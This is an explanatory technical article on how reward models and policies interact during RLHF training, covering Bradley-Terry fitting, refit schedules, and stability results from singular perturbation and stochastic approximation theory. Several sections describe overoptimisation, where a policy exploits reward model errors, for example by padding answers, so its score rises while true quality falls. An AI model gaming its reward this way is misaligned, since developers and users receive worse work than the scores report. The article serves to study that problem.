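# Two-timescale learning dynamics of reward models and policies

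## Reward models, policies and the rates at which they are updated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot easily write a rule for it. It involves training two models, a policy and a reward model. The policy is the model developers want to improve, usually a language model that answers prompts. The reward model learns from people's comparisons to give each answer a numerical score, and the policy learns to produce answers with high scores. Developers often refit the reward model on the policy's newer answers, so each model keeps changing what the other has to learn. How the two models behave then depends on how fast each is updated relative to the other.

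Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. They used a reward model because a reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of experience, more than any person could watch. A reward model can learn from a modest number of human judgements and then score all of that experience. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Language model developers later adopted the method. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes it as a form of preference fine-tuning, along with direct alignment algorithms. Those algorithms train the policy directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, so they have no second learner with its own update rate.

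### The training loop

Training starts from a policy $\pi_0$, a language model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. For each prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ produces two answers, and a human rater picks the better one. The resulting dataset consists of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ is the losing answer.

To turn such choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has some underlying reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_0$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

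$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_1)\big)}$$

A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts who wins. Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters $\phi$ that make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ over the dataset. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities. The raw scores of two reward models, or of one reward model before and after a refit, are therefore comparable only after recentring.

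The policy, with parameters $\theta$, then trains on new answers of its own, which the reward model scores. The usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting policy. The divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and can be very small in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

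If the reward model never changed, this objective would have a known solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\lambda\big)$, which is the starting policy reweighted towards high-scoring answers. The policy would then reach this solution, called its settled value. Training approaches it in many small steps, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO also trains a critic, which estimates the current policy's expected reward, so a typical run contains a third learner that has to track changes in the other two.

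### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

A reward model only approximates the raters' preferences, and a policy optimised hard enough against it ends up exploiting its errors. The reward model's score then keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Measuring overoptimisation with human raters is expensive because they have to rate new answers from the policy at every stage of training.

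In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated this gold reward model's scores as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. They could then train a policy against a smaller model and measure the "true" quality of the policy's answers at any point in training. Most later experiments on the subject use some version of this set-up.

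Their curves rise and then fall. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. In these experiments $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The formula returns to zero at $e\,d^*$, so a policy that travels about 2.7 times the best distance has lost everything it gained. The KL penalty did not help in the way one might hope. At any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it, and the penalty only made the policy stop earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings, but on their evidence the penalty slows the policy down without making the reward model any more accurate.

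How far a policy can usefully be optimized also depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found, in theory and experiment, that the achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the policy's KL divergence budget. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. However, the theorem assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards. Once a policy has been trained on a reward model, its answers reflect information about the rewards, so the bound does not cover comparisons collected from it later.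 Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

The gold set-up captures errors in copying the labels, but not the gap between what raters choose and what they want. A small reward model may also share more quirks with a large one than with a person.

### Why the two learners are coupled

The policy depends on the reward model because it is trained to increase that model's scores. The reward model's accuracy depends in turn on how closely the policy's answers resemble the data the reward model was trained on. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that a reward model trained on limited feedback assigns inaccurate values to inputs unlike those in its training set. This matters little at first, because the raters compared answers from the same policy that is about to be trained. Every policy update then shifts the answers away from that dataset.

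More labels on answers from the old policy $\pi_0$ would remove only part of the reward model's error on answers from the current policy $\pi$. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers misspecification, the case where no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the raters' preferences everywhere. The best fit is then a compromise, and where it is accurate depends on which answers are in the data. Let $\phi^\circ$ be the best parameters on answers from $\pi_0$ and $\phi^*$ the best on answers from $\pi$. By definition, the loss of $\phi^\circ$ on the current policy's answers is at least as large as that of $\phi^*$. Unlimited data from $\pi_0$ leads to $\phi^\circ$, so any excess loss remains however many old answers the raters compare.

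As an invented example (Gao and colleagues also use answer length), suppose raters prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only represent a linear function of length. If it is fitted to answers of around 100 words, it scores longer answers higher. If it is fitted to answers of around 500 words, it scores them lower. Each fit is right near the lengths it was fitted to but badly wrong on the other side of 300 words.

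A refit updates the reward model on new or reweighted preference data. This improves the model's fit around the current policy but also changes the policy's objective. Christiano and colleagues chose their reinforcement learning algorithms partly for robustness to a changing reward, and Ackermann and colleagues reset the critic whenever they switch reward models, because its old estimates no longer apply. The policy in turn determines what data the next refit can learn from. Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, which would narrow the data for the following round, so they collected comparisons from several saved versions of the policy at once.

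### Four meanings of "update rate"

The update ratio is the speed of one learner's updates divided by the speed of the other's, but "speed" can refer to at least four quantities.

The learning rate sets the size of each parameter step. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used $10^{-5}$ for the reward model and $10^{-6}$ for the policy. The reward model's rate is ten times higher, but its behaviour may not change ten times faster, because equal parameter steps can have different effects in networks that differ in size and loss function.

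Update rates can also be compared by the number of gradient steps each learner takes per round. By this measure, the policy was updated more often than the reward model in the same experiments. The policy took 6,000 steps, while the reward model made five passes over its data. In the first round, that data held comparisons for 1,000 instructions, so the reward model took at most 5,000 steps, and far fewer if each step used a batch of comparisons.

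New labels arrive at their own rate, which often depends on the raters' working hours. Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, labelling and reward fitting side by side. They reduced the labelling rate in inverse proportion to elapsed training time, so each doubling of the run brought in about the same number of new labels. They wanted a decent reward model early and some capacity to adapt later.

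The last quantity is the distance the policy moves between refits. Bai and colleagues explain that the square root of the KL divergence is a natural unit for this distance because, for small changes in the policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the divergence grows roughly quadratically with training steps, so the distance grows roughly linearly.

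Two invented schedules show how these measures can give different results. Between refits, the policy takes 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ in schedule A and 1,000 steps at $4\times10^{-6}$ in schedule B. In both, the reward model takes 200 steps per refit at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Raters supply 1,000 new comparisons per round in A and 750 in B. Distance is assumed to be proportional to learning rate times steps, with A's policy covering a distance of 2.

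| Measure | Schedule A | Schedule B | Reward model relatively faster in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, reward model ÷ policy | 10 | 2.5 | A |
| Gradient steps per round, reward model ÷ policy | 0.1 | 0.2 | B |
| New comparisons per 1,000 policy steps | 500 | 750 | B |
| Distance the policy moves between refits | 2 | 4 | A |

The policy moves twice as far between refits in B as in A, and B collects fewer than 200 new comparisons per unit of distance, against 500 in A. Reporting only that B refits twice as often would therefore wrongly suggest that it is the more cautious scheme.

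Of the four, distance is probably the most relevant, since the reward model's errors depend on how far the answers have drifted from its data. It is still an imperfect measure because, as Gao and colleagues note, a policy can change in ways that don't affect reward, which increases KL divergence harmlessly, and a tiny, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. The refit interval, the amount of policy training between two refits, can therefore mean a number of steps or a distance, and a claim about it needs to specify which.

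### Frozen, periodic and online refitting

Developers can fit the reward model once and freeze it, refit it periodically after long blocks of policy training, or update it online after every small batch. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches at Google DeepMind, using batches of 64 prompts with one comparison per prompt. Their frozen version gathered every comparison from the starting policy. The periodic version retrained both models from their initial parameters every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons. The online version adjusted both models slightly after every batch.

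Names in the literature do not always match these distinctions. Bai and colleagues called their scheme "iterated online" RLHF, but they trained new reward models and policies roughly weekly, which makes it periodic as defined here. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an online procedure that adds a single comparison per iteration, then fits the reward model to all the data so far and solves the policy's problem in full. Its refit interval is as short as possible when measured in labels, but might be long when measured by how far the policy moves, because the policy goes all the way to its settled value each time.

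Refitting the reward model doesn't always require new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to produce than the starting policy was. Ideally they would do this after every policy update, but that takes too much computation, so they do it every 100,000 training samples. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model much more often, once after every few policy updates on each batch.

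The timing of updates can also depend on the state of training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) replaces the reward model with a generator of rubrics (written grading criteria), which also change during training. Its algorithm switches from training the policy to improving the rubrics when the policy's rewards have been saturated for some time, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

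Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches, so refitting the reward model as often as the budget allows may not be the best schedule. The toy case of answer length suggests how different schedules could lead to different outcomes. With a frozen reward model that rewards length, the policy's answers keep growing past 300 words. With rare refits on fresh data alone, the policy may oscillate, reaching 500 words before the reward model's slope reverses, then shrinking its answers to 100 before the slope reverses again. If the reward model refits quickly enough to track the policy, the slope flattens as answers approach 300 words, and the pair can settle. Timescale separation means an update ratio so large that the fast learner nearly settles before the slow one moves. The mathematics of coupled learners is most tractable under this condition,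 but real reward models learn from few and noisy labels and may never come that close to settling. Which update ratios let a reward model and a policy settle together, and which make them run away or oscillate?

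## Singular perturbation: when a fast learner can be treated as already settled

When the voltage supplied to an electric motor changes, the current responds almost at once, but the speed takes much longer to change. Engineers predicting the speed therefore often calculate the current as if it had already settled. Singular perturbation theory gives the conditions under which this shortcut is safe. The same conditions apply to a reward model that learns much faster than the policy it scores.

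In *Applications Of Singular Perturbation Techniques to Control Problem*, Kokotovic (1983) starts with the motor and notes that engineers simplified their models this way long before they knew the theory. This sometimes failed, because a controller designed for the simplified model can make the real system unstable.

### The standard form

Let $y$ describe the slow learner, here the policy, and $x$ the fast one, the reward model. With a small positive number $\varepsilon$, the standard form is

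$$y' = g(x,y), \qquad \varepsilon\, x' = f(x,y)$$

where a dash means the rate of change over time. Since $x' = f/\varepsilon$, a small $\varepsilon$ makes $x$ move quickly. If $f$ and $g$ are of similar size, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 corresponds to an update ratio of about 100. The equations treat training as smooth motion, which is reasonable when each step is small, and they leave out random noise and decreasing step sizes.

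If the policy stayed fixed at $y$, the reward model would settle at $x=\xi(y)$, the solution of $f(x,y)=0$. For a misspecified reward model, this settled value changes whenever the policy changes.

Putting the settled value in place of $x$ gives the reduced system:

$$y' = g(\xi(y),\,y)$$

This describes a policy trained against a reward model that is fully refitted at every instant. It contains no trace of where the reward model started, so it cannot describe the first moments of training, when $x$ may still be far from $\xi(y)$. For that phase, the theory uses a stretched time $\tau = t/\varepsilon$. On this scale $x$ moves at an ordinary speed while $y$ stays close to its starting point $y_0$:

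$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = f(x,\,y_0)$$

The brief initial phase is called the boundary layer, after Ludwig Prandtl's 1904 work on the thin layer of fluid next to a surface.

The settled value also has to be isolated, meaning that no other solution of $f(x,y)=0$ lies arbitrarily close to it. A reward model's raw scores are not isolated, because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes them only up to a constant and the solutions therefore form a continuous line. Kokotovic describes the same problem in a circuit where a tiny resistance connects two capacitors. Setting the resistance to zero makes the two voltages equal without fixing either of them. Replacing one voltage with the capacitance-weighted average of the two, which changes slowly, gives the other voltage a well-defined settled value. For a reward model, the equivalent step is to let $x$ stand for recentred scores instead of raw parameters.

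### Tikhonov's theorem

The main result goes back to papers that the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov published in 1948 and 1952. Bockmayr (2014), in *Singular perturbation theory*, condenses its hypotheses to three:

1. For each $y$, the equation $f(x,y)=0$ has a unique, smooth solution $x=\xi(y)$, and all eigenvalues of the matrix $\partial f/\partial x$ at that solution have negative real parts. In other words, a small displacement of $x$ dies away if $y$ stays still.
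2. The reduced system has a solution on some time interval from 0 to $T$.
3. The fast variable starts in the basin of attraction of $\xi(y_0)$, the set of starting points from which it would reach $\xi(y_0)$ with $y$ held at $y_0$.

Under these conditions, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the true $y(t)$ approaches the solution of the reduced system over the whole interval. The true $x(t)$ approaches the settled value everywhere except in the boundary layer, which becomes arbitrarily short. Kokotovic gives the error as proportional to $\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ roughly halves the error.

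*On Tykhonov's theorem for convergence of solutions of slow and fast systems* (Lobry, Sari and Touhami, 1998) explains a gap in Tikhonov's original statement. He argued that if the settled value is stable for every $y$ in a closed and bounded region, then it is uniformly stable there. Simple counterexamples show that this is false, because the basin of attraction can become arbitrarily small as $y$ moves through the region. The repaired theorem assumes a basin with some fixed minimum radius. Without that assumption, a reward model that would recover from small errors at each policy along the way might still lose track of a moving policy if the errors it can recover from keep getting smaller.

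The theorem also covers only a finite time interval. Lobry and colleagues extend it to all later times, provided the reduced system has a stable resting point and $y$ starts in its basin of attraction. Their version still holds with small errors in $f$, $g$ and the starting values, which is useful because nobody knows the equations of a real training run exactly.

### When the fast part is unstable

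If the first hypothesis fails, one can often still solve $f(x,y)=0$ and write down a reduced system, but the real system may never follow it. Lobry and colleagues note that the fast variable may run off to infinity or approach a more complicated pattern of motion instead of a point. Kokotovic gives an example with three candidates for the settled value:

$$\varepsilon x' = -(x+yt)(x-2)(x-4)$$

The candidates are $x=-yt$, $x=2$ and $x=4$. The equilibrium at $x=2$ is unstable, so $x$ moves away from it on either side. If $x$ starts below 2, it approaches $-yt$, and the reduced system is $y'=-y$, which decays to zero. If $x$ starts above 2, it approaches 4, and the reduced system is $y'=y^2t/4$, whose solution from $y=1$ reaches infinity at $t=2\sqrt2$ (about 2.8). The starting value of $x$ therefore determines which reduced system applies, but neither reduced system includes that value. In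 Kokotovic's simulations, the approximate and exact curves for $x$ were almost indistinguishable even at $\varepsilon=0.3$, so the theory can work well with only a modest separation of timescales once the right branch is known.

A fast system that is stable whenever the slow variable is held still can be unstable when that variable moves. Kokotovic considers $\varepsilon x' = D(t)\,x$, where the matrix $D(t)$ changes over time. This system can be unstable at $\varepsilon=1$ even if all the eigenvalues of $D(t)$ have negative real parts at every instant. It becomes stable for small enough $\varepsilon$ if those real parts stay below some fixed negative number and $D(t)$ changes at a bounded rate. A reward model could therefore converge for every fixed policy and yet fail to keep up with a changing one.

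For linear systems the reduction is a short calculation. Write the pair as $y'=Ay+Bx$ and $\varepsilon x'=Cy+Dx$. The settled value is $x=-D^{-1}Cy$, and the reduced system is

$$y' = (A - BD^{-1}C)\,y$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the eigenvalues of the full system split into a slow group close to the eigenvalues of $A-BD^{-1}C$ and a fast group close to those of $D/\varepsilon$. *Stability criteria for singularly perturbed impulsive linear switched systems* (2025) uses the same formula for systems whose coefficients switch from time to time and whose variables can jump, and again requires $D$ to be stable in every mode. If some minimum time passes between switches, instability carries over from the reduced system to the full one, as stability does. In that case, if the reduced system is exponentially unstable, so is the full system for all small enough $\varepsilon$, and speeding up the fast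 learner cannot stabilize the pair.

### A model of exploitation and penalty

Two invented equations are enough to show how stable parts can form an unstable whole. Let $e$ be how far the policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, say by writing answers that are too long, and let $r$ be the penalty on excess length that the reward model has learned:

$$e' = e - 4r, \qquad r' = b\,(e - r)$$

With no penalty, exploitation grows at rate 1, because each gain in score encourages even longer answers. Each unit of penalty counteracts this growth with a strength of 4. The reward model moves its penalty towards $e$ at a speed set by $b$. The constants 1 and 4 are invented, so the thresholds below are not estimates for any real training run.

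Dividing the second equation by $b$ puts the model in standard form with $\varepsilon=1/b$. If $e$ stays still, $r$ converges to $e$ for any positive $b$, so the fast part is stable. Substituting $r=e$ gives the reduced system $e'=-3e$, which is stable too. The full pair has the eigenvalues

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-b) \pm \sqrt{(1-b)^2 - 12b}}{2}$$

and these have negative real parts only if $b$ exceeds 1.

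| Speed of the reward model, $b$ | Eigenvalues | What happens to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.25 \pm 1.20i$ | Oscillates with growing swings |
| 2 | $-0.5 \pm 2.40i$ | Oscillates and dies away |
| 20 | $-4$ and $-15$ | Dies away without oscillating |
| 100 | $-3.1$ and $-95.9$ | Dies away, nearly as the reduced system predicts |
| Reduced system | $-3$ | Dies away |

At $b=0.5$ the penalty rises so slowly that answers are already far too long when it catches up. It is still high after they have shortened, so the policy then makes them too short. Each full cycle is about 3.7 times as large as the one before. At $b=1$ the cycles stay the same size, and at $b=2$ each cycle is about 27% as large as the last. The oscillation disappears once $b$ exceeds $7+4\sqrt3$, or about 13.9.

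The threshold is 1 because exploitation grows at rate 1 without a penalty, and the reward model has to correct the policy's error faster than it grows. If $b$ is below about 0.07, the policy diverges without oscillating. A frozen reward model is the extreme case, $b=0$, where the penalty never changes and nothing stops the growth.

Exploitation ends soonest when the reward model learns at an intermediate speed. The reward model and policy settle fastest near $b=13.9$, where their slowest component decays at a rate of about 6.5. As $b$ rises further, that rate falls towards 3, the reduced system's rate. A very large update ratio makes the pair easy to analyse, but it isn't the best schedule in this model, even ignoring the extra refits it requires.

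Reversing one sign shows why the fast part must be stable. If the reward model's equation were $r'=-b(e-r)$, the penalty would move away from $e$, but it would still be at rest when $r=e$, so the reduced system would still be $e'=-3e$. At $b=20$, however, the full pair has eigenvalues of about 23.5 and $-2.5$, so solutions from almost any starting point grow without bound. Raising $b$ makes them grow faster.

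### How small $\varepsilon$ has to be

Kokotovic shows that a linear system is stable whenever $\varepsilon$ is below some threshold $\varepsilon^*$, provided that the fast part and the reduced system are both stable and, if the coefficients vary, that the rate conditions above hold. In the exploitation model $\varepsilon^*$ is exactly 1, but for most systems the theorem shows only that a threshold exists. In nonlinear systems, $\varepsilon$ can also affect how large a disturbance the system can recover from. In one of Kokotovic's examples, the theory guarantees recovery from starting values of the fast variable up to 10 when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.01, and up to 20 when it is below 0.005.

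*Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) calculates a usable bound for controllers that steer a physical system, such as a power grid, to its best operating point. The controller follows the gradient of a cost. Ideally it would evaluate that gradient at the state the system will settle into, but it uses the measured state instead. A policy is in a similar position when it trains on the current reward model's scores instead of those of a fully refitted one.

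The bound combines three constants. The first, $\gamma$, measures how quickly the physical system returns to its settled value. The second, $\zeta$, measures how much a change in the controller's output disturbs it, and $L$ measures how strongly the controller reacts to an error in the measured state. The system is stable whenever

$$\varepsilon < \varepsilon^* = \frac{\gamma}{\zeta L}$$

The proof uses a weighted sum of two quantities, the cost at the settled value and a measure of how far the system is from that value. Each quantity contributes a term that decreases the sum. The coupling between the fast and slow parts adds cross terms that can increase it, and these grow with $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon < \varepsilon^*$, the weights can be chosen so that the decreasing terms always outweigh the cross terms, and the sum always falls.

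For the exploitation model, we can take $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ as 1, and $L$ is 4, so the bound is $\varepsilon<1/4$, or $b>4$. This is stricter than the exact condition, $b>1$, because $L$ measures how strongly the penalty acts on the policy but not how fast exploitation grows by itself. If the policy's equation were $e'=ae-4r$, with $a$ between 0 and 4, the exact threshold would be $b>a$, but the bound would still be $b>4$. Because the formula uses only $\gamma$, $\zeta$ and $L$, it has to cover the worst case, so it is almost exact at $a=3.9$ but requires a reward model four times faster than necessary at $a=1$.

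The gap was larger in two randomly generated systems that Hauswirth and colleagues simulated, each with 20 state variables and 5 inputs. One became unstable only above about $10\varepsilon^*$ and the other only above about $290\varepsilon^*$. At $200\varepsilon^*$, the second still converged, but much more slowly than its reduced system. A pair can thus slow down well before it becomes unstable, so slow convergence may be an early sign that the timescale separation is getting too small.

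Stability also depends on the slow learner's algorithm. For gradient descent with momentum, the stability condition replaces $\varepsilon$ with the square of the gain divided by the damping, so stronger damping allows faster updates. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, in its continuous form, reduces its damping over time. It works on the reduced system, but Hauswirth and colleagues show that it eventually becomes unstable when coupled to a system with its own dynamics. With costs that have sharp corners, such as an absolute value, the controller keeps switching direction at full strength around the minimum and never settles.

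The paper also derives a more general bound, which covers algorithms with internal memory but is stricter. For ordinary gradient descent on a strongly convex objective, it is at least twice as strict as the specialised bound, and on the exploitation model it would require $b>8$.

### Contraction and small-gain conditions

The constants $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ come from a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from rest that always decreases, and finding a good one can be difficult. Cothren, Bullo and Dall'Anese (2023), in *Online Feedback Optimization and Singular Perturbation via Contraction Theory*, replace it with constants that can be read more directly from the equations. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other at some minimum exponential rate. If the fast part contracts at rate $c$ and the reduced system is contracting too, their condition is

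$$\varepsilon < \frac{c^2}{\ell_1 \ell_2}$$

where $\ell_1$ bounds the slow variable's effect on the fast equation and $\ell_2$ the fast variable's effect on the slow one. The exploitation model has $c=1$, $\ell_1=1$ and $\ell_2=4$, so the answer is again $b>4$.

The agreement is easier to understand through the reward model's lag, $z=r-e$. From the two equations of the model,

$$z' = -(b-4)\,z + 3e, \qquad e' = -3e - 4z$$

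If $b$ exceeds 4, the lag shrinks even without the coupling. If $b$ lies between 1 and 4, the lag would grow without the coupling, but the two coupling terms have opposite signs and together counteract this growth. Cothren and colleagues' bound uses only the strength of the coupling, not its sign, so it cannot account for this effect.

The contraction method therefore gives no better threshold on this example. Its advantage is a closed formula for how far each variable strays from the reduced system's prediction. Earlier results usually gave one bound for both variables together, or showed only that the error is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Both errors go to zero unless conditions outside the pair keep changing, in which case they stay within a range that narrows as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller and widens as the changes get faster. In RLHF, the changing conditions might be the prompts or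 the raters' standards. The method also doesn't require the slow variable to be stable when the fast one is held fixed. The exploitation model would fail that requirement, because its policy runs away from any fixed penalty.

Small-gain theorems require weak coupling instead of separated speeds. A learner's gain is the size of its response to a unit change in the other learner. If the product of the two gains is below 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it passes around the loop, whatever the update ratio. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS*, prove a result of this kind for controllers that reach their target within a fixed time from any starting point. Their condition is $\mu>K(\ell+\gamma)$. Here $\mu$ measures the curvature of the reduced cost, $K$ how strongly the controller reacts to errors in the fast variable, $\ell$ how far the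 settled value moves with the slow variable, and $\gamma$ (not the constant in the earlier bound) the fast part's sensitivity to its input.

The exploitation model has $\mu=3$, $K=4$ and $\ell=1$, so it fails the condition for any value of $\gamma$. The condition doesn't involve $b$, so it can't hold for a model that is unstable when $b$ is below 1. If exploitation instead faded by itself, with $e'=-ce-4r$ for some positive $c$, a constant penalty of 1 would shift $e$ by $4/c$. The reward model's own gain is 1, so the product of the gains would be below 1 when $c$ exceeds 4. This pair is stable for every positive $c$ and $b$, so the small-gain condition is also stricter than necessary. A strong KL penalty could conceivably make exploitation fade in this way, and the update ratio would then matter much less.

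A stable pair may still settle at a different solution from the one the reduced system reaches. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the cost $(y^2-1)^2$, which has equally good minima at $-1$ and $1$. The example couples a gradient controller to a system that oscillates before it settles, and starts it from the same point with different values of $\varepsilon$. The reduced system goes to $1$. The coupled system goes to $1$, goes to $-1$ or diverges, depending on $\varepsilon$. If several policies could satisfy a reward model, the update ratio may influence which one training reaches, even when every run looks stable.

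Developers could try to estimate these constants for a real reward model and policy. They could hold the policy still, disturb the reward model and time its return to the settled value. They could then move the policy a known distance and measure how far the settled scores shift, and finally alter the scores and measure how much the policy's updates change. Hauswirth and colleagues (2019) suggest something similar for physical systems, where engineers can often infer $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ from how fast the system settles without a controller. But the bounds need constants that hold wherever training might go. Cothren and colleagues need the constants to hold only within a convex region that the learners never leave, but nobody can easily identify such a region in advance for a neural network. Estimates made early in a run may also be too optimistic later, when the policy has moved to answers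 on which the reward model learns more slowly.

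## Two-timescale stochastic approximation: convergence theorems and rates

Singular perturbation theory treats training as smooth motion, but every real update of a reward model or policy depends on a random batch of answers and labels. Stochastic approximation is the theory of such noisy updates. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced it in 1951 as a way to find the zero of a function that one can measure only with error. The basic update is

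$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + a_n\big(h(\theta_n) + M_{n+1}\big)$$

where $h(\theta)$ is the average direction of the update, $M_{n+1}$ is noise that averages to zero, and $a_n$ is the step size. If $\theta$ is an estimate of an average rating, for instance, then $h(\theta)$ is the true average minus $\theta$. With $a_n = 1/(n+1)$ the update computes the running average of all ratings so far.

When the steps are small, the noise in successive updates largely cancels, and $\theta$ stays close to a solution of the ordinary differential equation $\theta' = h(\theta)$. Step $n$ moves this solution forward by a time $a_n$. The usual requirements on the step sizes are

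$$\sum_n a_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n a_n^2 < \infty$$

The step sizes must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The first condition lets the total time grow without limit, so the updates cannot stall before they reach a solution. The second keeps the accumulated noise finite. Steps of $1/n$ satisfy both conditions, constant steps violate the second, and steps of $1/n^2$ violate the first.

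### Borkar's theorem

Two coupled learners need two such updates. As before, $x$ is the fast learner (the reward model) and $y$ the slow one (the policy):

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n\big(f(x_n,y_n) + M_{n+1}\big), \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + b_n\big(g(x_n,y_n) + N_{n+1}\big)$$

Vivek Borkar proved the basic convergence theorem for this pair in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (1997). Its standard modern form, which allows slightly more general noise than the original, has seven conditions:

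1. The functions $f$ and $g$ are Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs.
2. Both $\sum a_n$ and $\sum b_n$ are infinite, and both $\sum a_n^2$ and $\sum b_n^2$ are finite.
3. The ratio $b_n/a_n$ tends to zero.
4. Given everything that has happened so far, the noise terms average to zero, and their variance is at most a constant times $1+\|x_n\|^2+\|y_n\|^2$.
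5. For each fixed $y$, the equation $x'=f(x,y)$ leads from every starting point to a unique settled value $\xi(y)$, which is itself a Lipschitz function of $y$.
6. The reduced system $y'=g(\xi(y),y)$ leads from every starting point to a unique resting point $y^*$.
7. With probability 1, the sequences $x_n$ and $y_n$ stay bounded.

Under the theorem's assumptions, $y_n$ converges to $y^*$ and $x_n$ to $\xi(y^*)$ with probability 1. The ratio $b_n/a_n$ corresponds to $\varepsilon$ in Tikhonov's theorem, except that it shrinks during the run.

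The proof has two stages, each with its own clock. On the fast clock, step $n$ takes a time $a_n$, so it helps to write the slow update as

$$y_{n+1} = y_n + a_n\,\frac{b_n}{a_n}\big(g(x_n,y_n)+N_{n+1}\big)$$

Because $b_n/a_n$ tends to zero, $y$ changes more and more slowly on this timescale, and the pair tracks solutions of $x'=f(x,y)$ and $y'=0$. Condition 5 then implies that the lag $x_n-\xi(y_n)$ goes to zero.

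On the slow clock, step $n$ lasts $b_n$. Replacing $g(x_n,y_n)$ with $g(\xi(y_n),y_n)$ introduces an error of at most a constant times the lag, which vanishes, as shown in the first stage. The slow learner therefore tracks the reduced system and, by condition 6, converges to $y^*$. Both stages need condition 7 because the noise and the tracking errors could otherwise grow with the parameters.

### How fast the ratio shrinks

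For the differential equations, a constant ratio below some threshold was sufficient. In *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004) point out that this threshold depends on $f$ and $g$, which are usually unknown. They describe a ratio that tends to zero as the safe choice, since it eventually falls below any positive threshold.

One pair of schedules that satisfies the conditions is $a_n = n^{-2/3}$ and $b_n = n^{-1}$, which gives a ratio of $n^{-1/3}$:

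| Step $n$ | $a_n$ (reward model) | $b_n$ (policy) | Ratio $b_n/a_n$ | Time on the fast clock | Time on the slow clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.215 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 27.6 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0001 | 0.046 | 62.2 | 9.8 |

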